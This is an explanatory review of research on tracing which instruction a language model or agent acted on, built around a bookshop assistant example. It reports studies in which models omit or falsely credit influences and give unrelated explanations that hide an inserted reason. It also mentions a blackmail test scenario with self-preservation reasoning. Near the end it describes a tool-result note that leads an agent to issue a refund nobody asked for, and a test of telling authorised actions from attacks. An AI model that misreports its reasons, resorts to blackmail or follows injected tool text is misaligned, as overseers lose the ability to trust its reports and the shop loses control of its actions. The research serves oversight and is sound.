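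*How Language Models Choose Sides* shows that predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow is easier than controlling which one it follows. The researchers trained classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from just before it began its reply. The best one predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction, and which request came from the system and which from the user.

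The researchers then tried to change the outcome by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations while the model wrote. Without this addition, the model followed the system in 13 per cent of its coherent replies on four types of conflict. Adding the pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 16 per cent, while adding an average of four patterns, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53 per cent. A pattern can therefore predict the output very well but have little effect on it.

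*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) reports a clearer case of unused information. The study examined how models choose between sentence structures, and found that activations encoded an error signal the models didn't use when producing text. Likewise, a classifier might detect the customer's request for French in the activations even if that request had no effect on the reply.

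### Backup pathways

Like instructions, the parts of a model can be redundant. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". A few of the model's 144 attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Disabling these heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5 per cent, because other heads made up for the loss.

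Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the test and found that the margin fell by 0.28, or 11 per cent, from 2.57. Disabling the three main heads together with eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head while the main heads are working. They therefore disable each candidate twice, first with the main heads working and then with them disabled, and look for heads whose effect is larger the second time. This method ranks a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model.

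Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that such parts are dormant. They weakened the main signal in steps, rather than deleting it, while four models judged whether statements were true. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough to switch it on. But 68 of the 81 components they tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Most of these had been counteracting the main signal all along, and did so less as it weakened. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small also behaved this way.

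On either account, disabling the main component makes it look less important than it was. A component that was working against the main one affected the original output, while a dormant backup did not. The evidence comes from tasks in which models complete names or judge facts, so it remains unclear how often either happens when a model follows instructions.

### A proposed experiment on the two requests

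The following proposed experiment requires an open model that answers in French if either the shop or the customer asks for it, and in English otherwise.

1. Run the original prompt, with both requests for French. Record what every attention head takes from the tokens of each request, including the final punctuation.
2. Run a neutral version, with both requests replaced by phrases of the same length that don't mention language.
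3. Run the neutral version again, but make the heads take from the shop's phrase exactly what they took from the shop's request in step 1. Calculate the restored effect $R$, using the logits of "Bonjour" and "Hello".
4. Do the same for the customer's request.

The test should copy what the heads took, as well as the activations at the request. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the two requests compete for them. With the shop's request gone, a head might take more from the customer's request than it did originally, which would make this an ordinary isolation test. Copying the original amounts keeps the customer's route as it was and removes the shop's, as Halpern does with the two rocks.

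| Effect restored by the shop's request | Effect restored by the customer's request | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Almost none | The shop's request produced the French, and the customer's was a backup |
| Almost none | Nearly all | The customer's request produced the French, and the shop's was a backup |
| Nearly all | Nearly all | Both requests were active, and either was enough |
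| About half | About half | The model pooled the two requests |
| Almost none | Almost none | The routes work only in combination, or the information went through other tokens |

The last result would leave the question open. The experimenter could then restore both routes together, to see whether their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, and could extend the recording to the tokens between the requests.

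The second and third results need a further check, because the customer's tokens come after the shop's request and might carry information from it. To test this, the experimenter could repeat step 1 with a neutral phrase in place of the customer's request. If copying what the heads take from that phrase also restores the French, the information must have come from the shop's request. As a second control, copying what the heads take from "Be polite" should not restore the French.

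The bookshop owner can't run this experiment on a commercial model if she can see only its replies, though the company that makes the model could. She could try it on an open model, but the result might not apply to her assistant, because models differ widely in how they treat system and user instructions.

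## Can a model say which instruction it acted on?

An owner who can't see inside the model and doesn't want to pay for hundreds of reruns can ask the model which instruction it acted on. Suppose the bookshop's owner asks why the reply was in French, and the assistant answers that its instructions call for French. That may be true, but anyone who had read the prompt and the reply, as the assistant has, would give the same explanation whether or not the instruction had any effect. If she asked why the reply was polite, the assistant would probably name "Be polite", even though it is polite by default.

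The model's explanation is a claim about what would have happened without the instruction. The owner can test it by deleting the instruction and running the prompt again.

### Scoring a report against a removal test

*Did the Model Use That?* ran this check on thousands of answers. The researchers gave models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, along with a piece of information that pointed to an answer. This was usually a suggestion from a user who said they weren't sure. The researchers asked the model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON:", followed by any information its answer depended on, or "none".

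To find out whether the answer did depend on the suggestion, the researchers drew four more answers to the same question without it. Let $s$ be the suggested answer, $a$ the model's answer when it had the suggestion, and $c$ the number of the four later answers that match $s$. The suggestion is

$$\begin{cases} \text{influential} & \text{if } a = s \text{ and } c \le 1 \\ \text{non-influential} & \text{if } a \neq s \text{ or } c \ge 3 \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

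A model's report of what influenced its answer can leave out information that did (an omission) or credit information that didn't (a false attribution). One model answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times when asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and wrote that it had relied on nothing, which is an omission. The same model could already answer that Monopoly has 32 houses, but when a user suggested 32, it made a false attribution by writing that it would not have given this answer without the suggestion.

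The overall score is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,P(\text{credited} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{not credited} \mid \text{non-influential})\,\right]$$

A model that always credits the suggestion gets 1 for the first rate and 0 for the second, so it scores 0.50. A model that never credits it, or one that guesses, also scores 0.50.

The runs without the suggestion also lacked the request for a "RELIED ON" line, so the comparison changed two things. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation can affect the decision. The effect on a trivia answer is probably small. The bookshop owner can avoid the problem by asking for the explanation only after the model has written its reply.

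### Eleven frontier models

The researchers tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions, each with a correct suggestion and again with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. These are six of the eleven:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
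| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

When a suggestion influenced the output, nine of the eleven models credited it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited these nearly as often as the influential ones, so its reports give a user almost no information about which suggestions mattered.

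When an instruction influenced the answer but the final line named nothing, the rest of the answer revealed the influence at most 3 per cent of the time.

The models might have interpreted "depends on" more loosely than the researchers did. To check this, the researchers told three open models to name only information without which the answer would have been different. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.07, and the other two models didn't improve, so a misunderstanding probably explains little of the problem in those models.

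### What the reasoning discloses

Many models write a reasoning trace, a passage of working that comes before the answer and that the user may not see. The trace often mentions an influence that the answer omits. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve open models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the trace and the answer for words related to the hint:

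| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In one case, a model worked out the correct option in an anatomy question, noted that the answer key gave C, and answered only "C". Many of the omissions are like this. A one-letter answer has no room to mention anything else, so the 55.4 per cent partly reflects how briefly some models answer. The share ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across models.

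Young selected cases by whether the answer matched the hint, but some models would have chosen the same wrong option without it, so his figures don't measure how often the hint changed the answer. The word search is also crude, since words such as "pattern" or "source" can appear in a trace for other reasons.

The same difficulty affects an earlier result that *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. The difference may reflect selective reporting, but a helpful hint often points to an answer the model would have reached by itself, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

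Traces are more reliable when the model has to work out a cue before using it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hid cues in arithmetic and logic puzzles and tested eleven models. When a model needed written working to decode the cue, that working appeared in the trace, and models tended to write it out even when they didn't need it. An instruction such as "Answer in French" needs no decoding, so a model can follow it without mentioning it.

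*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used cues that are closer to style instructions, because they were preferences rather than answers. In all fifteen models, a stated decision to use the cue appeared in the trace more often when the cue was explicit than when it was implicit, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool. If that pattern holds for the bookshop, "Please answer in French" should appear in the trace more often than a preference the model has to infer, for example because the customer writes in French. The study did not measure whether the model's answer depended on what the trace mentioned. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so a mention in the trace may have no effect on the answer.

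Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether outputs depend on the reasoning trace by writing sentences into it. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a reason to leave out an item that normally appeared over 99 per cent of the time. The item then appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of lists, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the models why it was missing. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the three models disclosed it in 1.0, 5.1 and 17.9 per cent of cases. When the reason was milder, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name, the rates were 14.2, 35.3 and 70.9 per cent. When the models did not disclose the reason, they usually gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

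These disclosure rates may be too low for DeepSeek-R1. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions for 30,000 lists, so they apparently asked why the item was missing even when it wasn't. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44 per cent of the lists with a milder reason. Among those that omitted it, the disclosure rate could have been as high as 63 per cent instead of 35. The two Qwen models kept the item much less often, so this problem affects them less.

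When the researchers put the same sentence in the user's message instead, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. This was only a case study, but it suggests that models attribute their behaviour to an explicit request more readily than to a reason that appears to be their own.

### Training the report

*Did the Model Use That?* found that training a model to acknowledge influences more often in its reasoning did not improve how well its final answers reported them. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on traces that stated when a suggestion was shaping the answer. Its balanced accuracy was then 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, where it credited none of the influential suggestions.

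The model may have learned to omit the suggestion because the training examples often ended in "RELIED ON: none". The researchers therefore repeated the training without that line, and the scores were almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.50.

Their own method, CREDIT, trains the final line directly:

1. The model answers a question with a piece of information in the prompt, and writes a "RELIED ON" line.
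2. It answers the question four more times without the information, which gives the influence label.
3. The researchers rewrite the line to agree with the label, and leave the reasoning and the answer alone.
4. They train the model to produce the corrected responses.

No person has to judge what influenced the model, because the labels come from its own answers. Training used user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. These are the results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions that weren't in the training data:

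| Model | Before training | After training | After training, when answer and suggestion agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

When the researchers gave each training example the corrected line from a different example, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50. The improvement therefore came from the labels, not from practice at writing the line.

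The last column matters most for instructions. A model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it, so crediting the suggestion whenever the two agree works well for wrong suggestions and raises the overall score. This rule is useless when the answer and the suggestion always agree, as with the bookshop's reply, which agrees with every instruction. On the 1,708 questions used for the commercial models, the four trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81 overall but only 0.69 to 0.75 when the answer agreed with the suggestion.

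Agreement remained the main source of false attributions after training. In a sample that also included the other kinds of information, 139 of Qwen3-8B's 142 false attributions were for answers that agreed with the information. False attributions were more common when the model was less sure of its own answer. The model falsely credited the information 16 per cent of the time when all four of the answers it gave without the information agreed with it, and 40 per cent of the time when only three did.

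### From trivia answers to instructions

Most instructions don't point to an answer. To apply CREDIT's definition to "Answer in French", the owner would delete the instruction, draw four replies and count how many were still in French. This works when a property is nearly always present or nearly always absent without the instruction. But suppose the property appears in half of the replies drawn without the instruction. If the original reply had the property, chance alone will make the label "influential" 31 per cent of the time, "non-influential" 31 per cent of the time and "unscored" the rest of the time. For tone or length, the owner would need many more than four replies, and a report that allowed for degrees of influence.

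The definition also misses instructions that affect a reply without being followed. If a wrong suggestion prompts the model to explain the error, the suggestion counts as non-influential because the answer doesn't match it. The false instruction to add by subtracting, which made a correct answer more likely, would count as non-influential for the same reason.

The results for notes in the system prompt are the most directly relevant to the bookshop, and the least encouraging. One note gave an answer and described it as an answer key for grading only. Training barely changed Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for this note, from 0.62 to 0.63, and the model omitted 72 per cent of the influential notes, compared with 17 per cent of influential user suggestions. Training had never included system-prompt notes, which might explain the problem. The label "for grading only" might also have discouraged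 disclosure, but results were no better for a neutral note, which Qwen3-8B almost always followed but credited in only 2 per cent of influential cases after training.

Commercial models varied widely on these notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the answer key in 92 per cent of the cases where it was influential and never credited it falsely, but it credited only 8 per cent of influential user suggestions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited the answer key when it was influential, but there were only 8 and 14 such cases, respectively. With the neutral note, six of eight models made false attributions at least 29 per cent of the time. A model's accuracy about customers' requests is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy about the shop's instructions.

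Redundant instructions cause a different problem. CREDIT's definition labels both requests for French non-influential, because each is enough without the other, so a model that reports "none" is counted as correct. A model trained on these labels could also learn to say that neither instruction 3 nor instruction 4 kept the price out. *Did the Model Use That?* acknowledges that identifying pieces of information that matter only jointly would require runs with combinations removed. Its tests with two or three pieces used conflicting answers, so they don't show how the trained models report redundant pieces.

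### When only the wording changes

A model's report may also depend on how a situation is described. Szeider (2026) tests this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* by changing the description but not the situation. A report is semantically invariant if it stays the same when only the description changes.

Szeider gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a task that they couldn't complete, because the system rejected every submission with a new error. With every action, the model had to rate how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool that was described as clearing strain and restoring a neutral state, but that didn't help with the task. After a model used this tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had less effect in all four models, lowering ratings by between 0 and 0.57 points.

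The tool's description was mainly responsible. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's response neutral, ratings still fell by 1.29 points. He then added an instruction to report only on task outcomes and ignore language about strain, but ratings still fell after Gemini and Grok used the tool. Claude stopped using it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

Szeider suggests that the ratings may be unfaithful text that fits the description, or that the description may have changed something inside the model that the ratings accurately reflect, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. Either way, the ratings don't show whether the task is going well.

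The result is only indirect evidence about instructions, because the models were reporting on their state rather than on which instruction they had followed. But the bookshop owner could adapt the test by changing "Be polite" to "Essential rule: be polite" and asking again why the reply was polite. She would first need to confirm that deleting the line still makes no difference, since the stronger wording could make the line affect the reply. If the assistant then names the rule more often than before, the emphasis is affecting its explanation.

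### Introspection or learned prediction?

A model might report accurately because it has learned to predict its own behaviour, without introspection (access to the process that produced the answer). For example, it could attribute its answers to the suggestion only on obscure questions, because it usually can't answer those without help.

*Did the Model Use That?* claims only that the model's reports are accurate, and its evidence shows how well influence can be predicted without them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on answers that agreed with the suggestion, to predict from the question and the suggested answer whether the suggestion had influenced the model. Given one case with influence and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 78 per cent of the time. Adding the model's own report raised this to 87 per cent, so the report contained information the classifier lacked.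 But when the classifier's inputs also included whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 91 per cent without the report, and adding the report then raised this by only about 3 points.

The limited transfer to other kinds of information also suggests that the model predicts its dependence on an input rather than detecting it. If the model had learned to detect its dependence on any input, training should have helped with all kinds. But training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its balanced accuracy for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. This isn't conclusive, because the model may have detected the influence but learned to express it only by crediting the user.

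Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap between detecting an influence and mentioning it. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" before "stayed late at the office", and recorded whether the model's decision changed. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the word had mattered. The correlation between these answers and the real effects rose from near zero to about 0.54, but the models' ordinary explanations still didn't mention the words. A second kind of training rewarded explanations that mentioned a word if and only if it had changed the decision. This raised the correlation between mentions and effects to 0.54 in one model and 0.40 in the other.

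One of the two models, trained only on inserted words, then showed a correlation of 0.18 for a different influence, a user's stated opinion. Cheah and colleagues take this as a hint that the model had learned a general rule about disclosure. The effect was small, and it did not appear in the other model or when the training and test influences were swapped. Cheah and colleagues also calculated the training labels from the original models' decisions, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions moving towards the labels.

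A stronger test of introspection would change the cause of the reply without changing the text. In an open model, an experimenter could block the shop's request for French from affecting the reply, so that only the customer's request could produce the same French sentence. If the model's report then switched from the shop to the customer, the model must have used something besides the words of the prompt and reply. The experimenter would have to keep the altered activations while asking the question, because reprocessing the conversation would undo the change.

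The owner doesn't need to settle this before using the reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models' explanations to other models that had to predict the first models' behaviour. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still badly misleading. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 explained a choice about whether a car should swerve, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

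For the bookshop, the assistant's reports may be most useful for deciding what to test. If the owner asks why there was no price and the assistant names instructions 3 and 4, both would count as false attributions under CREDIT's rule. But the answer would also lead her to delete the two instructions together, and that test shows they matter.

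## Which instruction is behind an action taken after many steps?

So far, the bookshop's assistant has answered each message with a single reply. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It can write a plan, call a tool (a program that looks up information or performs an action), read the result and decide what to do next. Everything it writes or reads becomes part of the prompt for the next step.

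Suppose the owner gives the assistant tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds. A customer asks, "Where is my parcel?", and the assistant does the following:

1. It looks up the order. The record includes a note: "Delayed. Refund the customer if they ask."
2. It checks that the customer's payment went through.
3. It writes a plan to refund the order.
4. It calls the refund tool.
5. It tells the customer about the refund.

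The customer didn't ask for a refund, so the owner wants to know which instruction led to it. The candidates are her own instruction 6 and the note, although the note came from a tool call rather than the system prompt. She also has to decide which step to examine, because the model issued the refund in step 4 but may only have been carrying out the plan from step 3.

### Effects that travel through later steps

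Text can matter to an agent because of what it leads the agent to do next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. A model given only that passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent used the name in its next search and found the party.

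To see how common this is, they took 1,000 questions, deleted one document at a time from what the agent had read, and re-ran the rest of the search. Across 23,322 documents, a document's usefulness to a model that saw only that document and the question had almost no correlation (−0.026) with its usefulness to the agent. For 35.7 per cent of the documents, deletion made the agent do worse overall even though the document alone hadn't improved the model's answer. That share may be too high, because it counts any net loss, however small, and some losses could be due to chance.

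An instruction can also keep influencing a model after it is removed from the prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They then removed the hint from the prompt and copied in the model's earlier reasoning, which never mentioned the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer.

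The owner therefore has to decide when to delete an instruction. If she deletes instruction 6 just before step 4, the plan is still in the prompt, so the assistant will probably issue the refund anyway. To measure the instruction's whole effect, she has to delete it before step 1 and rerun all the steps.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a general method for such tests. The experimenter records everything the agent saw and did, changes one step, and reruns the agent from that point many times. The effect of the change is the share of reruns that end in a different outcome from the original.

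There are five possible changes. The experimenter can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. The fifth, which Shah uses to find the responsible step, is to redraw the action, meaning that the same model makes the same decision again from the same prompt. Suppose the owner redraws each step 100 times (the results are invented):

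| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 38% |
| 2. Check the payment | 41% |
| 3. Plan the refund | 44% |
| 4. Call the refund tool | 100% |
| 5. Tell the customer | 100% |

When the owner redraws step 2, the assistant also makes a new plan, and the new plan prevents the refund. This makes checking the payment seem as important as planning the refund. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. Here it is step 3, after which the assistant always issues the refund.

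This identifies the step but not the instruction. To find the instruction, the owner can edit the history as it stood after step 1 and re-run from step 2. Suppose 3 of 100 reruns end in a refund when the owner removes the note, and 39 of 100 do when the owner removes only instruction 6. The baseline for both is the 41 per cent from redrawing step 2, since those reruns start at the same point with nothing removed. The note made a large difference, and instruction 6 made little or none from step 2 on.

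For steps that interact, Shah uses Shapley values, which average what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be added. Adding a step means keeping its original action while the model redraws the actions of steps not yet added. He tested this on an artificial process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those two steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third scored about zero. The unrounded scores added up to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91.

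That total fits a process in which a redrawn step goes wrong again 30 per cent of the time. With both steps redrawn, the failure recurs in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of runs. Keeping one original mistake raises this to 30 per cent, and keeping both raises it to 100 per cent. Keeping a given step's mistake adds 0.21 to the probability of failure if the other step is redrawn and 0.70 if the other mistake is kept, an average of 0.455.

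If either mistake alone would have been enough to cause the failure, the two scores would again be equal, because Shapley values don't distinguish redundancy from synergy. The point-of-commitment rule would identify only the earlier step, since that step already guarantees the failure and redrawing the later one can't prevent it.

Shah also tested the rule on an artificial three-step process, where it correctly picked out the middle step. His only demonstration beyond these artificial processes uses a customer-support agent with simulated tools. The results show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but they don't show how accurate the method is on real agents.

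### Judges that only read the transcript

A language model can act as a judge by reading the record of a run, which takes much less compute than re-running it. Shah argues that such judges are unreliable because they rarely find the step responsible for a failure, citing *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from systems in which several agents work together, and three experts marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best judge found the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

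Judges have since improved. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that simple judges built on newer models identified the right step in 14.7 to 37.5 per cent of the same failures. Their method, which first maps how later steps used the results of earlier ones, reached 48.9 to 52.7 per cent without re-running anything. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0 per cent for another method.

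Some of the remaining errors may come from the experts' labels, because the experts also worked from transcripts and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgements. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. On a sample of these cases, Deng and colleagues' simple judges scored 64 to 72 per cent and their own method scored up to 80.3 per cent. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so part of the improvement could come from an easier test.

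These judges all look for mistakes, but the bookshop's assistant may have made none, because it could have followed the note exactly as written. Answering the owner's question therefore requires a different kind of search.

### Re-running later steps or holding them fixed

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that the result of a replay depends on how the experimenter handles the later steps. The experimenter can rerun them with new random draws, as in Shah's method, rerun them with the original draws, or hold them at their original actions.

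Mahale compares the three on an artificial process with four steps. Each of the first three chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second is a retrieval, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The first and third steps affect nothing. If $a_2$ is the retrieval's value and $a_4$ the tool call's, the outcome is

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}a_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_4$$

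In the original run, both values are 1, so $y = 1$. These are the average changes in $y$ when the experimenter redraws each step:

| Step redrawn | Later steps use new draws | Later steps use original draws | Later steps held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect on the outcome | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. No effect on the outcome | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

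With new draws, the first step gets the same score as the retrieval, because redrawing it also redraws the retrieval. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the process, so more reruns wouldn't help. With the original draws, both irrelevant steps score exactly zero. Holding the tool call fixed leaves only the retrieval's direct effect, −0.25. The other −0.25 passes through the tool call.

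A step can score zero and still affect the outcome. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's value. With the same random draws, it would also reverse any new value, so the changes to the two halves of the outcome cancel and the retrieval scores zero. The retrieval's direct effect on the outcome in those runs still averages 0.25 in size.

In all 60 runs, the point-of-commitment rule chose the tool call. In 52 of them, the retrieval had the largest effect under the original draws. Mahale doesn't treat either answer as wrong. The tool call was the last point where the outcome could have changed, and the retrieval supplied the value that the tool call usually copied. In the refund example, the owner probably cares more about where the decision came from.

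As with single replies, it is difficult to reuse the original draws once two texts diverge. Holding later actions fixed can also produce runs that make no sense, because a click from the original run may have no target in the altered one. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action and let the agent continue. Its next choice matched the original run in only 28.1 per cent of pairs, partly because the two runs were often on different pages.

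Even a small change needs a control run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) copied coding agents partway through a task, then continued some copies with a different model and others with the same one. When the switch came early, 74 to 77 per cent of the switched copies departed from the original at the next action. Among the copies that kept the same model, 35 per cent did so in one set of tests and 6 per cent in the other. These experiments changed the model rather than an instruction, but the bookshop owner needs the same kind of control to know how often her assistant would have acted differently even if the instruction had stayed the same.

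Some actions can't be repeated. The owner doesn't want to send 100 real refunds, so she needs a simulated refund tool. Liu and Li (2026) survey research on agents in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*. They rank re-running as stronger evidence than tracing where information went, but note that re-running is limited by hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services. The agent's text history is not enough to reconstruct these. Mahale points out that the European Union's right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, while the record-keeping duties that could support an explanation won't apply to many high-risk systems until December 2027.

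### When the agent recovers

An agent may restore what the experimenter removed. If the owner deletes the plan to issue a refund, the assistant may write the same plan one step later. The refund would then still happen, so the original plan would seem to have had no effect.

Macar and colleagues measured this in a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. They resampled a sentence of the model's reasoning until the idea in it no longer came back. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had more effect. When the researchers resampled each sentence only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

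Whether to prevent recovery depends on what the owner wants to know. To find out whether deleting the note will stop the refunds, she should let the assistant recover, as it could in ordinary use. To find out whether the idea of a refund was necessary, she has to keep that idea out for the rest of the run.

A changed action can also go unnoticed because the final check is too coarse. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had three models regenerate one important action, then replayed the original later tool calls and final answer. In 23 of 78 cases, the task still counted as a success although the regenerated action or its immediate effect was different. In 22 of those 23, the model had called the right tool, so checking the tool's name would also have missed the change. The owner should therefore treat the refund itself, including its amount and recipient,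 as the target property, rather than checking only whether the conversation ended well.

### From the decisive component to the decisive sentence

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescore the original action against parts of the recorded history, without re-running the agent. They first find the component (a message, tool result, piece of reasoning or another action) that contributed most to the action, then the sentence within that component that contributed most.

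The first stage reveals the history to the model one component at a time. If $C_1, \dots, C_i$ are the components revealed so far and $a$ is the action, the score of component $C_i$ is

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

A large value means that the action became much more likely when the model saw that component. The second stage takes the history $H$ up to and including a high-scoring component, and gives each sentence $s$ in the component the sum of two scores:

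$$\underbrace{\log p(a \mid H) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s)}_{\text{removal}} + \underbrace{\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid H)}_{\text{isolation}}$$

In one of their cases, a financial assistant recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. Within that message, the highest-scoring sentence was the one about the laptop helping the user earn $800. The method can therefore explain an action that goes against an instruction, even when the run contains no obvious error.

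Qian and colleagues evaluated the second stage on eight runs they had constructed for the purpose. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to the action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct 93.75 per cent of the time, compared with 81.25 per cent for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. At least one of its top three sentences was always correct. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The evaluation also measures agreement with people's judgements about which sentences contributed to the action, and those judgements may be wrong. The evidence for the first stage consists of case studies.

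The credit a component gets in the first stage depends on its order. If two components are each enough to produce the action, the first gets nearly all the credit, and if both are needed, the second does. The first stage also credits the most recent link in a chain. In the refund example, the assistant's own plan might raise the probability of the refund call more than the note did, even if the note prompted the plan. The owner could then apply the method again to explain the plan.

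The sentence score has a limitation too. The two terms with the full history cancel, which leaves

$$\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid H \setminus s)$$

This score compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given everything except the sentence. The score is close to zero when either of two sentences is enough to produce the action, because both probabilities are high. It may also be close to zero when both sentences are needed, because both probabilities are low. The owner should therefore look at the removal and isolation results separately before adding them.

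### Influence and authority

Even if the tests show that the note caused the refund, the owner still doesn't know whether the assistant should have followed it. That depends on who wrote the note, and deleting the same words gives the same results whoever wrote them. The note may have been a legitimate instruction if it came from her staff, but the courier company had no right to decide the shop's refunds.

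Ahad and colleagues tested whether a causal score can distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user may give Alice's account number, or the agent may have to look it up with a tool. The number has to influence the transfer in either case, but the user chose the recipient, and supplying the number gives the tool no authority.

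They built 24 matched cases of this kind. In each, the user's permission, the action and its intended effect stayed the same, and only the source of one required value changed, from the user to a legitimate tool. The score was based on removal tests and compared how much the user's request and the text from outside sources each supported the action. A lower score meant that the action looked more like the result of an attack.

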